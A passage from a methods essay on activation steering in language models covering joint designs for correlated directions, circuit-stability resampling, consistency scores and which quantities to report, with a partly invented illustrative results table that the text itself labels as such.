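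Even 512 rows leave considerable uncertainty about pairs of directions. A correlation near zero estimated from 512 pairs of runs has a 95% margin of about ±0.09, so the estimate for a pair of directions responsible for 5% of the variance could easily be indistinguishable from zero. With 45 pairs of directions, about two would fall outside their 95% intervals by chance. Both problems are good reasons to run joint designs only on the directions that pass the screen.

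For a few directions, a full grid is simpler. Testing every combination of seven sizes per direction takes 49 runs for two directions, 343 for three and 2,401 for four. The grid gives every interaction among the tested sizes without sampling error, although it can miss a narrow threshold between them. For five directions, the grid needs 16,807 runs, while the Sobol design with pairs needs only 6,144.

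### Directions that depend on each other

Step sizes drawn independently can combine values that never occur together. Suppose that an activation starts at the average and that its projections on two directions have a correlation of 0.8 over ordinary inputs. For steps of a and b natural standard deviations, the distance from the average, allowing for the correlation, is

√[(a² − 2 · 0.8ab + b²) / (1 − 0.8²)]

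Steps of +2 and +2 give a distance of 2.1, which is fairly ordinary, but steps of +2 and −2 give 6.3, which is very unusual even though each step is modest by itself.

Scholbeck and colleagues describe the same problem for a model's inputs. One remedy they mention is to compute derivatives or elementary effects only in regions with plenty of training data. For directions, a researcher could similarly skip combinations of step sizes beyond a chosen distance, but the remaining step sizes would not be independent, so the usual Sobol formulas would not apply. The researcher could instead report elementary effects, treat strongly correlated directions as one group, or use swaps between prompts, which preserve the dependence within the part they replace.

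Directions can also overlap geometrically. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, a step of 1 along one moves the activation's projection on the other by 0.8. Making them perpendicular removes the overlap but changes what at least one of them represents, so researchers should report which vector they altered.

### Repeating the study

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search for it. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching one connection varied across prompts, typically with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

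They then drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit each time. Across three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared an average of 56% of the connections found in either. Two circuits of 20 connections each would have roughly this overlap if they had 14 in common. Paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with an overlap of 80%.

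Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts in GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, and found different circuits at different noise amplitudes. They tested amplitudes from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most near 0.2. They recommend sweeping the intervention strength and reporting stability under at least 100 resamplings. They tentatively suggest an overlap of 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

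Applying this advice to directions is an inference, but the same sources of variation are present. Resampling prompts takes almost no compute, because the researcher can reuse the recorded outputs. An average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean if the standard deviation is half the mean, but the same precision requires 900 prompts if the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean.

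The direction is also an estimate, and resampling it requires new runs. Estimating one direction from 20 resampled sets of examples and testing each version at 13 strengths on 100 prompts takes 26,000 runs. Results from Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this is worthwhile. They extracted a second gender direction for each model from a different dataset. In the loan task, Llama's slope barely changed, from −5.11 to −4.82, but Ministral 8B's went from −2.36 to −0.93, even though its two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.89. For Saul-7B, a legal model, two race directions gave slopes of 19.66 and 4.62 points for the rate of criminal convictions. They came from different layers, which may explain much of the difference.

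An average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts. An effect of +4 on every prompt has the same average as +12 on two thirds of prompts and −12 on the rest. A consistency score, the share of prompts on which the effect has the same sign as the average, is 100% in the first case and 67% in the second. Braun's finding that steering often has the opposite effect on some inputs suggests that this score is worth reporting at each strength.

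### What to report

The refusal curve from the beginning, with its steps now in natural standard deviations, is −0.4a + 0.08a². Suppose that a second direction, b, also affects refusal and interacts with the first:

log-odds = −0.4a + 0.08a² + 0.3b + 0.1ab

The table shows what a report on these two directions could contain, for steps drawn evenly from two ranges. The last four rows are invented too, because they can't be calculated from the formula.

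| Reported quantity | Range of ±2 | Range of ±8 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of a at the natural state | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Effect of a alone at the negative end | +1.12 | +8.32 |
| Effect of a alone at the positive end | −0.48 | +1.92 |
| Strength at which a's effect changes sign | none besides 0 | +5 |
| First-order index of a, b | 0.62, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.16 |
| Total-order index of a, b | 0.67, 0.38 | 0.84, 0.53 |
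| Largest pair | a and b, 0.05 | a and b, 0.37 |
| 95% interval for a's effect at the positive end | −0.61 to −0.35 | +0.40 to +3.44 |
| Prompts that agree with that effect's sign | 91% | 64% |
| Largest effect of random directions of equal length | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Coherent responses at the ends of the range | 100% | 96% |

The table should accompany a plot of the full response curve for each direction. Either column alone would mislead readers, because the results depend on the range. Within natural variation, a positive step along direction a lowers refusal and the directions' effects are nearly additive, but over the wider range, a strong positive step raises refusal and the interaction accounts for more than a third of the variance.

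The resampling intervals follow the advice of Méloux and colleagues, and the random directions are a common but weak control. The other rows are inferred from how earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions. Releasing the individual outputs, including any generated text, would let other researchers recompute the indices for other ranges and check the judge's ratings.

### When a simple sweep is enough

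Many studies don't need Sobol indices. Researchers can test a claim about one direction directly by measuring a response curve with both signs, many prompts and a suitable control. For most such claims, this is a better use of computation, because the Sobol design with pairs on one prompt takes about as many runs as testing one direction at 13 strengths on 866 prompts.

A sweep may also be enough for several directions if their interactions are small at the strengths that matter. For ten directions at one size and sign, the four-run formula can check this with 56 runs per prompt: one unmodified run, ten single steps and 45 pairs. If every pairwise interaction is small compared with the separate effects, adding up the separate curves is a reasonable approximation at that size. The check doesn't cover larger steps, the opposite signs or interactions among three or more directions, so anyone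 who plans to steer along all ten at once should also test that combination.
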